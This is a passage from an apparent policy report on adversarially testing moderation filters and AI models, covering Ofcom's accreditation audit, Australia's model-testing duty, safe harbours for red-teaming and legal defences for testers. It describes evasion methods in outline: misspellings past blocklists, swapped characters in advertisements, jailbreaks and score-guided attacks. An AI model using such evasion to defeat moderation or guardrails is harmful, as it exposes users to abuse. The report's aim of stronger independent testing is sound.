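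The second stage would have tested every tool in a category on the same data, so its results would have been comparable, which developers' own results usually aren't. Ofcom discussed where it might get the data, how to keep it up to date, and how to reduce the risk that developers had already used it to build their tools. The data needed to include harmless material as well as illegal material, and ideally much more harmless than illegal, because most of what these tools process on a real service is harmless.

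The consultation replies, which Ofcom summarised alongside its advice, show that it would be hard to agree on the test data. The National Crime Agency, which leads UK policing of serious and organised crime, wanted a stated ratio of illegal to harmless material and a mix of real, synthetic and partly synthetic images. It thought that running every tool on the same real abuse images could build trust, but asked who would supply and store them legally. Another respondent said that a classifier built to spot sexual extortion might label a request for abuse images as harmless. That classifier could score badly on a shared dataset because it was tested on a task its developer never claimed it could do. Google said that companies and countries define terrorism content differently. Ofcom would probably have needed several datasets, each with its own labels, to treat every tool fairly.

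One respondent recommended the face technology evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as a model, partly because they return results quickly. They are a good precedent for a public body that measures competing products itself, but a regulator can hold photographs of faces far more easily than photographs of child abuse.

### What the audit asks about attacks

The draft standards that Ofcom published with its advice on 8 May 2026 keep only the audit. (The government published the final standards in September.) An assessor marks each of the developer's answers with 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, or 0 if the evidence is missing or appears misleading. Each principle has several objectives, and the score for an objective is the points earned as a percentage of the points available. A tool needs at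 least 80 for the objective on performance metrics, 40 for every other objective and 60 for each principle. It also needs an overall score of at least 60:

overall score = 0.3 × technical performance + 0.3 × fairness + 0.3 × robustness + 0.1 × maintainability

A score of 80 for performance metrics means that the developer has measured its tool thoroughly and documented the results. Like the other numbers, it is not a detection rate, so a tool that scores 80 might catch 70% of abuse images or 95%. The results must show that the tool can detect the illegal content and suits the services it was designed for, but the draft sets no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate.

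The false positive rate is the only figure that every developer must report. This requirement protects lawful users, but a tool that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero, so an assessor also needs recall. Ofcom lists recall, precision and accuracy among the other measures it would expect to see. For hash matching, it adds the collision rate, the chance that two different files produce the same hash.

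One of the robustness objectives deals with attacks. The tool must be able to respond effectively to "a wide range of adversarial attacks" while staying accurate. Ofcom's illustrative questions ask how the developer prevents circumvention, how it adapts the tool to new kinds of manipulation, and what happened when it simulated attacks. With three questions, the maximum is 15 points, and a tool needs 6 of them to reach 40%. Three hypothetical developers might score as follows:

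| Developer | Preventing circumvention | Adapting to new manipulation | Simulated attacks | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 | 40 | Pass |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | Fail |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 33 | Fail |

Developer A passes this objective without any evidence from simulated attacks, while C fails despite having tested its tool thoroughly against them. A would still need 60 points for robustness as a whole, but it could earn them with good answers about backups and server load. This is a serious weakness in a standard meant for tools that offenders will try to evade. Ofcom could fix it without new legislation, because it sets the questions itself and describes these as examples. It could, for instance, replace the three questions with several about simulated attacks, so that no developer could pass without answering some of them well.

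The five questions on ordinary performance are stricter. A developer needs 20 of 25 points, so it can give only one weak answer. Full marks on the first question require independent verification of the tool's performance, and full marks on the second require independent evaluations of its error rates. If an assessor applies this strictly, a developer with no outside verification gets one point for each. Even with full marks on the other three, it has 17 points, or 68%, and fails. Although Ofcom decided against independent tests of its own, its sample questions come close to requiring developers to hire someone else to run them. The description of a full-mark answer on simulated attacks mentions regular testing but no independent tester.

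Developers who built a tool without access to the underlying data, perhaps because it was illegal to hold, can ask the assessor to leave out some questions they can't answer. These include questions on bias and on checking the tool's output against expert judgement. The exemption is reasonable because few small firms could apply without it, but it removes evidence in the cases where an independent test would be most informative.

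Developers may also submit figures they already produce for other regulators. Google suggested using the moderation metrics that companies report under the DSA, and Ofcom agreed that these could be useful evidence. Reusing these figures would save work, but they provide little information about evasion.

### Why Ofcom rejected independent testing

Ofcom rejected mandatory independent tests for now on legal, technical and cost grounds, according to MLex.

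The cost estimates come from PUBLIC, a consultancy that Ofcom hired to study how the scheme could work. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025) gives these ranges for running it:

| | Set-up year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Audit only | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £146,000 to £628,000 |
| Audit and independent tests | £1.2 million to £9.3 million | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

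PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applicants in each accreditation period. If a period lasts four years, as Ofcom had proposed, the audit alone would cost between £0.8 million and £4.3 million including the set-up year, and an audit with tests would cost between £2.6 million and £13.7 million. The tests would add roughly £22,000 to £235,000 per tool, depending on how elaborate they are and how many developers apply. That would be a heavy burden for a small developer if it had to pay, but it seems a modest price for a regulator to know whether a tool works when it may order a large platform to scan private messages with that tool. PUBLIC based its study on desk research, 24 interviews and seven survey replies, so even these wide ranges are uncertain.

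The law allows only a limited number of organisations to handle child abuse images, and anyone running the tests would need formal agreements with an authorised holder. Ofcom would therefore have to build or hire a secure environment with enough computing power for tools that process images, video, text or web addresses. PUBLIC's interviewees preferred to keep abuse images on the tester's own premises rather than in the cloud, which reduces the legal risk but rules out the easiest way to get computing capacity.

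Ofcom also worried about deterring applicants. Several respondents had complained that accreditation was costly and complex, and Ofcom gave this as one reason for leaving the tests out. Fewer applicants could mean fewer accredited tools, and one respondent feared that a small group of suppliers could then charge high prices to any service that received a notice.

A stricter test can reduce the number of accredited tools in two ways. It can deter developers whose tools are good enough, which would be a loss, or it can exclude tools that are not good enough, which is the purpose of a minimum standard. Ofcom accepts the second point in its impact assessment, saying that if no tool met its recommended standards, this would probably show that no applicant had a sufficiently accurate one. It doesn't estimate how many good tools the tests would deter.

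Videntifier, a supplier of hash matching technology, suggested a cheaper option, in which developers would report their results on particular industry databases or on a standard one that Ofcom provided. Ofcom replied that it would have no straightforward way to know whether a developer had run such a test honestly, or had processed the data in a way that artificially improved the result. That objection is fair, but it applies at least as much to the tests that developers now run on data they choose themselves, so it supports having someone other than the developer run the test.

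Judging by its reasons, Ofcom might change its mind if another public body had already built a lawful, secure test environment, because that would remove most of the set-up cost. A larger market would also help, because Ofcom could lose a few applicants and still have tools to choose from.

The decision is a weaker precedent against compulsory testing than it may seem. Ofcom was designing a scheme that developers can ignore, so every extra requirement risked leaving it without any tools. That risk would not arise if platforms had a legal duty to test their own filters, because they couldn't avoid the test by not applying. The cost and the problem of illegal test material would remain.

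### Testing a tool on a particular service

After accrediting a tool and before issuing a notice, Ofcom will consider whether "independent compatibility testing" would help it judge if the tool suits the service. X had asked for continuous evaluation on X itself instead of on hypothetical services. Ofcom answered that it doesn't yet know who will have to use a tool when it accredits it, but would involve the platform once it is considering a notice.

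Testing on the actual service has a clear advantage, because a tool that recognises photographs well may do worse on a service that compresses every upload, or where people mostly share short videos. The National Crime Agency similarly suggested assessing the whole moderation process, because several tools together can produce different results from one tool alone. But Ofcom will decide case by case whether to have such a compatibility test, which doesn't necessarily include attempts to evade the tool. Ofcom should include them, since by then it knows which service is involved and can find out how offenders there hide their material.

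Ofcom also left most questions about users' rights to this stage. Supporters of a campaign by the Open Rights Group, which defends digital rights, wanted accreditation to cover the dangers a tool itself creates, such as hash inversion, in which an attacker recreates an image from its hash. X argued that no tool can identify specific content in end-to-end encrypted messages without compromising the encryption, and that Ofcom therefore shouldn't accredit tools for that use. Ofcom declined to rule out any type of technology in advance. It will weigh privacy and free expression when it considers a notice, because the effects depend on the service and the content.

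A test result also becomes less reliable when the developer changes the tool. PUBLIC suggested linking accreditation to a specific version, so that a significantly updated tool would need a new assessment before a notice could require its use. Deciding which updates are significant is difficult, because a new hash list may change what a tool catches more than a new version of its software does. Developers also have to update often to counter evasion, and requiring a full assessment every time would give them a reason to delay improvements. A short repeat test on a sample of altered files would be a better compromise.

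Several respondents said that tools built in-house work best because they fit the platform's particular risks. Ofcom agreed that a notice is unlikely to be necessary if a company's existing technology is effective enough. This gives companies a reason to measure how well their own filters cope with evasion, because the results would be their best evidence that they don't need to install someone else's tool.

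### Ofcom's codes and its power to demand a test

Ofcom's codes affect far more services than technology notices do. The first codes on illegal content, in force since March 2025, recommend that certain services use hash matching to find known child abuse images in public posts and detect links to such material. In May 2026 Ofcom confirmed amendments that extend hash matching to intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. Figueiredo (2026) notes in *UK intimate image abuse rules sharpen expectations for platforms, search engines* that services that choose another method must show that it meets the same duties.

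In June 2025 Ofcom proposed a broader approach in a package of additional safety measures, and in May 2026 it was still considering the responses and planned to publish its decision by autumn. Companies would assess whether technology exists that could find various kinds of harmful content on their service and is sufficiently accurate, effective and free from bias. If it does, they would have to use it to follow the code. Companies would therefore judge accuracy themselves, whereas a technology notice relies on an accreditor. They can hardly do so without measurements, but the word "accurate" alone doesn't specify whether to measure the tool on ordinary posts or on altered ones.

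Ofcom can use its information powers to require a company to test or demonstrate its systems, so it doesn't have to rely on what companies choose to measure. Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* reports that Ofcom is exploring "remote inspection notices", which would let it watch detection systems, moderation, algorithms and age checks in real time. The law firm describes this as a form of independent audit. Ofcom had already sent legally binding requests to Meta, TikTok and YouTube about how they protect children from harmful content.

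The value of such an inspection depends on who chooses the inputs. If officials only watch the filter process ordinary posts, they learn little that they couldn't learn from good company records. If they bring 200 altered posts that the company hasn't seen and ask its engineers to run them through a test copy, the inspection becomes an adversarial test. This test would avoid some of the obstacles to independent testing in the accreditation scheme, because the company supplies the system and, for harms such as bullying or hate speech, Ofcom could use posts that are legal to hold. However, inspections are discretionary, so companies can't know in advance whether they will face one, and Ofcom would need staff who can design a good set of attacks.

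For AI models, an official could also ask whether the company had followed the good practices in Ofcom's 2024 paper on red teaming, and what the results were.

### Australia's duty to test AI models

Ukie, the trade body for the UK games industry, asked Ofcom to follow Australian law and the DSA by adapting its requirements to the risks of different services. Ofcom replied that it couldn't do this when accrediting a tool, because the tool could be used on any kind of service. Australia doesn't have this problem, since its duties fall on the services.

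Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry bodies draft codes for their members and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, decides whether to register them. If a code doesn't protect users well enough, the commissioner can set a binding standard instead. One such standard has applied since December 2024 to a broad group of websites and apps that includes some generative AI services. If there is a significant risk that people will use a service to produce material such as child abuse images or terrorist propaganda, its provider must regularly review and test its models for that risk and adjust the models or add safeguards in response.

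This duty is closer to adversarial testing than anything in the UK's draft accuracy standards. To find out whether people could misuse its image generator, a company has to try harmful requests or close substitutes. The duty also continues after launch, which is useful because users keep discovering new jailbreaks. But the company chooses the attacks and judges the results, and there is no pass mark. A provider could claim to test its model regularly by trying 50 obvious prompts once a quarter, and still miss a jailbreak that a determined user might find in an afternoon.

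The UK's approach is almost the reverse of Australia's. Ofcom's sample questions cover evidence in great detail, including the length of performance studies and the records of simulated attacks, but only developers seeking accreditation have to answer them. Ofcom knows of no other regulator that has tried to accredit such tools or set minimum accuracy standards for them. The two approaches would work well together, since Australia's rule specifies who must test and when, and a regulator could use the British questions to judge the quality of that testing. Neither approach requires an outsider to carry out the attacks.

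Australia can enforce its duty with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies that break the standard. In 2025 the eSafety Commissioner formally warned a company behind several "nudify" services, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people, and the company withdrew them from Australia. But the regulator's complaint was that the company had failed to put proper safeguards in place. A harder case would be a company that has safeguards and tests them every few months, but uses tests too easy to show that the safeguards don't work.

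## Who can test, with what access and at what cost

Researchers, campaigners and the European Commission have already tested companies' filters without any law requiring it, using little more than ordinary user accounts on live services. They found real failures, but the companies mostly replied that the tests were too small or misleading. Settling such a dispute takes more access than a user account gives, and many of the testers with better access are chosen and paid by the company they test.

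### Test accounts posing as teenagers

In September 2024 Meta announced that it would move teenagers on Instagram into "Teen Accounts", which are private by default and have the strictest settings for messages and sensitive content. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested whether these protections and older ones worked. They published the results with several campaign groups in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025).

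The testers started from Meta's list of 53 safety features. They dropped six, mostly because these had little to do with safety, and wrote a scenario for each of the other 47. They used test accounts to play a teenager trying to get round restrictions, a supervising parent, and an adult or another teenager trying to contact the first teenager. They kept all the default settings, as a parent giving a child a new phone would, and tested the accounts right after creating them and again two weeks later.

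They rated 30 features (64%) red, meaning these no longer existed or were ineffective. Nine reduced harm but had notable limitations, and eight worked as advertised. Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts on teen safety, according to TribLive.

The 64% includes tools that Meta had already withdrawn, so it isn't the failure rate of Instagram's current protections. It also gives a small reminder the same weight as a block on messages from strangers. The campaigners wanted the US Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, so they had an interest in a bad result. But they published their scoring rules and detailed findings, which Meta could check, and the researchers didn't help write the demands for legislation.

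In 2026 a team led by Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, applied the method to 86 child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that 51 failed. Nine never appeared, even when the testers followed the company's instructions. Another 34 existed but didn't do their job or were trivial to get round, and the last eight were too hard for a child to find in the settings. So half of the features (43 of 86) did not work, and the overall failure rate of about 60% includes the eight that were only hard to find.

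MobileSyrup reports failure rates of 50% for TikTok, 55% for YouTube, 66% for Instagram and 73% for Snapchat. Snapchat's rate is based on only 11 features, so the ranking is less reliable than it appears.

Two of the three scenarios described in Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* were adversarial. In one, a teenager tried to get round a safety feature, and in the other, a malicious adult tried to bypass the protections on a teenager's account. Many features relied on a list of blocked words, and misspelling a word was enough to get past them. Other features failed without any attack. TikTok is supposed to stop minors searching for material on self-harm and eating disorders, but it suggested such searches to a test account. Instagram's prompt to reconsider an abusive comment didn't appear when one test teenager openly bullied another.

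YouTube replied that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that the tools gave them confidence. That figure doesn't show that the tools work, since parents can feel confident about a filter that a misspelling defeats. TikTok said an internal review had confirmed that its features worked as intended, and offered to help the researchers understand the app. It may be right about some of its features, but its statement contained no results that anyone could check.

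### Forbidden advertisements, reported posts and test purchases

Advertisements are convenient test material because platforms review them before publishing them. In October 2024 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements with false claims about the US election to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. It replaced some letters with numbers and symbols, which made the test adversarial. TikTok, which bans all political advertising, approved four and Facebook approved one. YouTube approved four but required identification before publishing any. Global Witness withdrew the advertisements before they could run. TikTok said it had approved its four by mistake at the first stage of moderation. Meta said such a limited test did not reflect how it enforces its rules at scale.

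Meta's objection to the numbers is reasonable, because a platform that approves one of eight such advertisements could have a true approval rate anywhere from below 1% to just over 50%. The test shows that swapping letters can get a forbidden advertisement approved, but it can't reliably rank the platforms.

The EU has used a much larger test since 2016 under its voluntary code on hate speech. Charities and public bodies report posts they consider illegal and record what the platforms do. In the 2022 round, 36 organisations sent about 3,600 notices. The companies assessed 64% of them within a day and removed 64% of the reported content. A revised code, which the Commission brought under the DSA in 2025, keeps this kind of monitoring. The monitoring isn't adversarial, and it doesn't measure detection, because a person has already found each post. A company could do very well even if its filter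 caught nothing, provided its moderators responded to reports promptly.

The Commission also uses mystery shoppers on online marketplaces. In July 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Temu had broken the DSA, partly because test purchases showed that consumers were very likely to find non-compliant products, such as baby toys and small electronics. The mystery shoppers measured the result of any evasion by sellers, since they looked for products that had already got past Temu's checks, but they did not try to evade the checks themselves. An adversarial test would require officials to pose as sellers and list a banned product under a disguised name.

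### What each level of access can show

| Access | What a tester can find | Main limitation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Whether forbidden material gets through on the live service | Few attempts, and no scores | Test posts may reach real users |
| Programming interface | Scores for thousands of posts, group by group | The filter may differ from the one a platform uses | Evaders can run the same searches |
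| Test copy of the system | Recall on original and altered posts, without exposing users | The copy may not match the live filter | Leaked results help evaders |
| Full inner access | Why the filter fails, and how near each post came to the threshold | Few people have the skill to use it | Leaks of private data, trade secrets or the model itself |

Testers with user accounts can find out whether the whole service works, including its human moderators, but they often can't tell which part failed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with refusals by AI models. Testers must also avoid causing the harm they are testing for. Global Witness could stop its advertisements before publication, and the Instagram testers could send abuse to accounts they controlled, but someone who posts real hate speech in a public group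 exposes other people to it.

A tester can use a programming interface to send posts automatically and see how the filter scores each one. At the time of the study by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service were free. A million posts of up to 100 characters would have cost about $100 at Amazon, $400 at Microsoft and $500 at Google. For some services, speed was a bigger constraint than price. Perspective accepted one query a second, so a million queries would have taken nearly 12 days, compared with about 11 hours at OpenAI's 25 a second. This kind of access suits filters that companies sell to others, but social media platforms generally don't offer outsiders an interface to the filters they run on their own users' posts.

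For a routine legal test, a test copy of the filter is probably the best choice, because no user sees the altered posts. The copy has to stay unchanged during the test, since otherwise nobody can repeat a result. Longpre and colleagues list a model that doesn't change among the things researchers often need and rarely get. The tester should also send a few of the same posts through ordinary accounts, to check that the live filter makes the same decisions as the copy.

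Full access to a filter's internals allows stronger attacks, because a tester's program can follow the filter's score and keep changing a post until the score falls below the threshold. It also lets the tester see which layer of an AI system blocked a request. But it gives the tester information that an evader or a competitor could use, and on a social media platform perhaps users' private messages too. Measuring recall under attack doesn't require this access, so it makes sense to reserve it for cases where a filter has failed and the company can't explain why.

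### Terms of service and the proposed safe harbour

A company can shut out unwelcome testers by enforcing its terms of service. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Edelson and her colleagues at New York University, who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Getting under the hood of big tech* (2022) reports that many outside auditors feel platforms treat them as adversaries, and recommends that regulators penalise companies that obstruct independent audits.

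Companies have even more control over who tests AI models, because people usually need an account to use one and nobody else sees the answers. Longpre and colleagues found that the leading AI companies' terms prohibited jailbreaking and bypassing guardrails, even for research. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One artist investigating whether Midjourney copied existing images had his account suspended repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Midjourney paid no refunds, so repeated suspensions could cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

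The threat of suspension affects what researchers study. According to Longpre and colleagues, some choose milder attacks or share their findings only with close contacts. Many work on Meta's Llama models, which they can download and test without risking an account. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did such research. It therefore can't show how many others gave up.

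The proposed safe harbours for researchers consist of two promises by AI companies. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tests its model in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under US computer fraud law and waive any terms that forbid it. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend such researchers, let them appeal, and restore accounts suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days, and stop at once if they came across other people's data.

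Criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer this well for lawsuits by making protection depend on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. They insist that the company must not be the sole judge of who acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. Judging conduct afterwards works less well for account suspensions, because a company has to act during the attack, when a researcher's jailbreak looks like anyone else's. They therefore suggest that universities or public bodies vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for their access keys. Meta had already shared social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way. Longpre and colleagues admit that this would achieve little if companies accepted only a few friendly partners.

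OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although its exact scope remained unclear. Researchers also asked for an exemption from the US ban on breaking digital locks, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, largely because it thought the companies' terms and account rules were the real obstacle. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who keep to certain conditions.

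A legal testing duty could stop platforms from using their terms to block official testers. Auditors under the DSA already have a right of access that doesn't depend on those terms. Lawmakers could give accredited testers the same right and make any contract term that forbids an authorised test unenforceable. Academics and campaigners without accreditation would still need a safe harbour.

### Testing without committing a crime

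A company's promise not to sue does not protect testers from prosecution. Someone who gets an image generator to produce child abuse material may commit a crime by making or possessing it, whatever the purpose. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, explained that UK law blocked companies from testing for this or exposed them to serious legal risk. As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

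Since 29 June 2026, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences, including making or possessing child abuse images, possessing extreme pornography and creating fake intimate images of adults. The regulations can set conditions, make it a crime to break them, and charge testers fees to cover the government's costs. Section 111 doesn't protect anyone until ministers make the regulations and authorise a tester.

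MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) names the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child abuse material online and gets it removed, as a possible tester. Greenberg, in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, expects technology companies to be among the testers. Section 111 only lets authorised people run tests that would otherwise be illegal. It doesn't oblige developers to submit a model or give testers access, although MLex describes the scheme as a new obligation on developers.

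The defence is also limited to testing whether technology can be used to create prohibited material, or was made or adapted for that. An authorised tester could therefore attack the guardrails of an image generator. But the defence doesn't appear to cover running altered abuse images through a platform's detection filter, because that has a different purpose. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation, but they would need a new Act to add another purpose.

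The Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images, though this part was not yet in force when section 111 took effect. Ofcom's staff, and anyone it hires or who assists it, will have a separate defence if they acted for the purposes of its online safety work. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new offences, confirms that the intelligence agencies have a similar defence. Ofcom could therefore hire a specialist laboratory to examine such a tool without the laboratory's staff needing separate authorisation for that offence.

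EU law is less clear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child abuse material, including general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against it. Recital 13 says the ban should not prevent "legitimate use" of a system in red teaming to find out whether it complies. But this applies only where national law has a "without right" defence, under which someone with a legitimate reason for handling such material commits no offence. Recital 15 adds that the bans don't rule out prosecution under other laws. The risk of prosecution may therefore vary between member states, so a tester should get a written legal opinion or the prosecutor's agreement before starting.

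Testers can do some of the work without illegal images. To test hash matching, they can add the hashes of harmless photographs to a separate copy of the hash list, crop or recolour the photographs, and count how many the filter still recognises. Hash matching doesn't depend on what a picture shows, so the filter should perform about as well on abuse images altered in the same ways. The method doesn't work for a classifier that has to recognise abuse in new images. Authorised holders of real material would have to test the classifier on their own premises, with software that the company supplies.

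### Six kinds of tester

The Ada Lovelace Institute classifies audits by who commissions them. A company carries out a first-party audit itself and pays an outside auditor for a second-party audit. A third-party audit is independent of the company. By this definition, the yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are second-party audits, even though the law calls them independent.

| Tester | Independence | Skill at attacking filters | Usual access | Example |
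|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Low to moderate: the company chooses and pays | Limited, though strong on records | Wide, under the DSA | KPMG's check of banned keywords in TikTok advertisements |
| Specialist laboratory | Depends on the client | High | Public interface, or more by contract | FAR.AI's comparison of four AI models |
| Academics | Fairly high, unless they need the company's goodwill | High on narrow subjects | Public interface or user accounts | Hartmann and colleagues on hate-speech filters |
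| Campaign group | High towards the company, but committed to a cause | Moderate, higher with researchers | User accounts | Fairplay on Instagram |
| Public institute | High | High on the most dangerous uses of AI | Varies; companies may give it models before release | The UK's AI Security Institute |
| Regulator | High | Often limited, but it can hire experts | The strongest legal powers | The Commission's test purchases |

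Accounting firms are the easiest choice for lawmakers, because they already audit the very large services and have the staff to do it every year. But they have done little work on filters, and a firm that is good at checking whether a quarterly measurement took place may not know how drug sellers disguise a product name. The DSA allows accounting firms to subcontract the attacks to a specialist laboratory. These laboratories are good at attacks, but there are few of them, and one that hopes to sell its services to an AI company has some reason to soften its public criticism.

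Academics often find problems that nobody asked them to look for, such as filters reacting to the mere name of a group. They aren't suited to mandatory yearly testing, because a university can't promise that someone will want to repeat the same test every year. Some also depend on company programmes for free use or deeper access. Longpre and colleagues report that applicants without contacts at the company sometimes never hear back, and worry that companies favour researchers who share their values.

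A campaign group can react within weeks to a new danger, and it doesn't depend on fees from the company it tests. But it tends to choose examples likely to fail, so its tests can prove that a weakness exists but can't be used to estimate how common it is. Regulators should treat these tests as a reason to investigate rather than as the basis for a fine.

Public institutes come closest to having everything a tester needs, at least for AI models. But the AI Security Institute concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and no comparable body tests hate-speech filters in 24 languages. A regulator has the strongest powers and could get the best access, but it needs staff who can use that access, and people with those skills can earn more at the companies they would be testing.

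In the most practical arrangement, the regulator would write the test and choose the tester, a laboratory would attack a test copy of the filter, and an accounting firm would check that the copy matched the live version and that the company fixed the flaws the laboratory found. Academics and campaigners would still be free to test the live service and contradict the official result.

### Who chooses and pays the tester

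Accreditation is the mildest way to make testers less dependent on the companies that pay them. A public body checks that testers are competent and can withdraw their accreditation for bad work. This would exclude the least competent testers, but the company would still choose among the accredited ones and could prefer a lenient one. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted regulators to build a market of trusted auditors and to support academic and civil society auditors.

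A stronger measure is for the regulator to assign the tester. UK law already allows something similar. Ofcom can appoint a "skilled person" to report on a service, and the company must pay that person directly. Testers assigned this way can't win repeat work by pleasing the company, although the company can still use its control over payment to pressure them. If companies instead paid into a common fund, the regulator could pay all testers a fixed fee. The EU already has a model for collecting the money, since the DSA requires very large services to pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income.

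The best evidence that such changes work comes from an experiment with factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had chosen and paid their own auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.

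The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. An improvised attack on a filter is also harder to repeat than a measurement of chimney smoke. But a regulator could cheaply catch a lenient tester by keeping back some of the altered posts, running them through the same test copy, and checking whether it gets the same recall as the tester did.

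In a more market-based scheme, the state licenses private verification bodies to set detailed tests and certify companies, and each company chooses which body to use. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed this for AI models and offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Competition could produce better tests than a regulator would write, but it could also reward whichever body is easiest to satisfy. The scheme would therefore depend on the state being willing to withdraw licences.

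US lawmakers have also proposed audits of platforms. The Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022 would have required large platforms to assess their risks and undergo independent audits, under a new bureau of the Federal Trade Commission. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. The Kids Online Safety Act would have required public reports based on independent audits. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but it also lapsed, and its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. Platforms would have paid for their own audits under both bills, creating the same problem as in the EU.

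### What a test would cost

Few sources give the cost of testing a filter, and the available prices cover only parts of the work. Querying any of the five services with 500 altered posts of 200 characters each would have cost at most 50 cents at the rates Hartmann and colleagues recorded.

People's time is much more expensive. If a tester needs five minutes to find and alter each post, 500 posts take about 42 hours. Three reviewers who each check all 500 at 600 posts an hour, the pace of the labeller in Wei and colleagues' study, add two and a half hours in total. With planning, analysis and a report, one test might take a skilled person two or three weeks. A platform that had to test five rules in each of the EU's 24 official languages would need 120 tests, or roughly five to seven years of one person's work. These times are guesses, and software that generates the alterations could reduce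 them a lot. A very large service could easily afford that much work every year, but a forum with ten employees could not.

Testing with illegal material is far more expensive, mainly because it requires secure facilities, according to PUBLIC's estimates for Ofcom. Most of the money goes on setting up the facility, so the cost per tool would fall if several regulators shared one.

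## Technical standards, and the example of compulsory attack tests in banking

No agreed standard currently exists for testing a moderation filter by attacking it. Existing documents provide vocabulary, advice on planning a test and, for chatbots, ready-made sets of harmful requests. None specifies which altered posts to use or what recall is good enough. Banks in the EU already have to undergo simulated attacks under detailed rules, but those rules don't set a pass mark either.

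### What a tester could use today

The most thorough vocabulary for attacks comes from NIST, the US standards institute. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its development or use, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. In their scheme, respelling a slur until it gets past a classifier is an evasion attack, and jailbreaking a chatbot is a form of prompt injection. Every type has a code, so two testers can establish that they tried the same kind of attack, though they would still have to state how many attempts they made. The vocabulary is voluntary, and NIST deliberately does not specify how much risk is acceptable, since that depends on what the system is for.

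ISO and IEC, which jointly publish international computing standards, have documents on planning tests. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies existing software testing standards to AI and has testers choose methods based on the system's risks. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, on red teaming, would be more useful for testing filters. It should explain how to choose attacks, carry them out and report the findings for any type of AI system, including a hate-speech classifier. But work on it only began in April 2025, and *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, still listed it as a project in August 2026.

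ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, also unfinished, covers systems that answer a text prompt with text. That includes chatbots and probably language models used as moderators, but not image generators. According to InDiplomacy (2026), Singapore proposed it in April 2026 as a common method for benchmarks and red teaming that would make results easier to compare.

One finished standard does cover platforms' moderation. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, whose full members are companies that run digital services, wrote a framework for trust and safety teams, the staff who handle harmful content and behaviour. In June 2025 it became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025). Companies use it to judge how mature their practices are in five areas: product development, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency.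 Under the standard, larger companies and those whose services have more impact should choose a deeper assessment.

eco's *Applying the DTSP Safe Framework to Hosting, Registries, and Registrars* (2026), a summary of an industry webinar, reports that two of the Partnership's staff presented this method as guidance rather than a certification scheme. The method evaluates a company's people, processes and technology, so a platform with well-documented routines could do well even if its filter missed most altered posts. The framework is for internal use and leaves out public reporting. It also warns that highly prescriptive rules are likely to be too broad or too narrow, because services face different risks. That is a fair point, although it comes from an industry that such rules would bind. The Partnership is now exploring how to add trust and safety to existing certifications, so a stricter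 scheme may follow.

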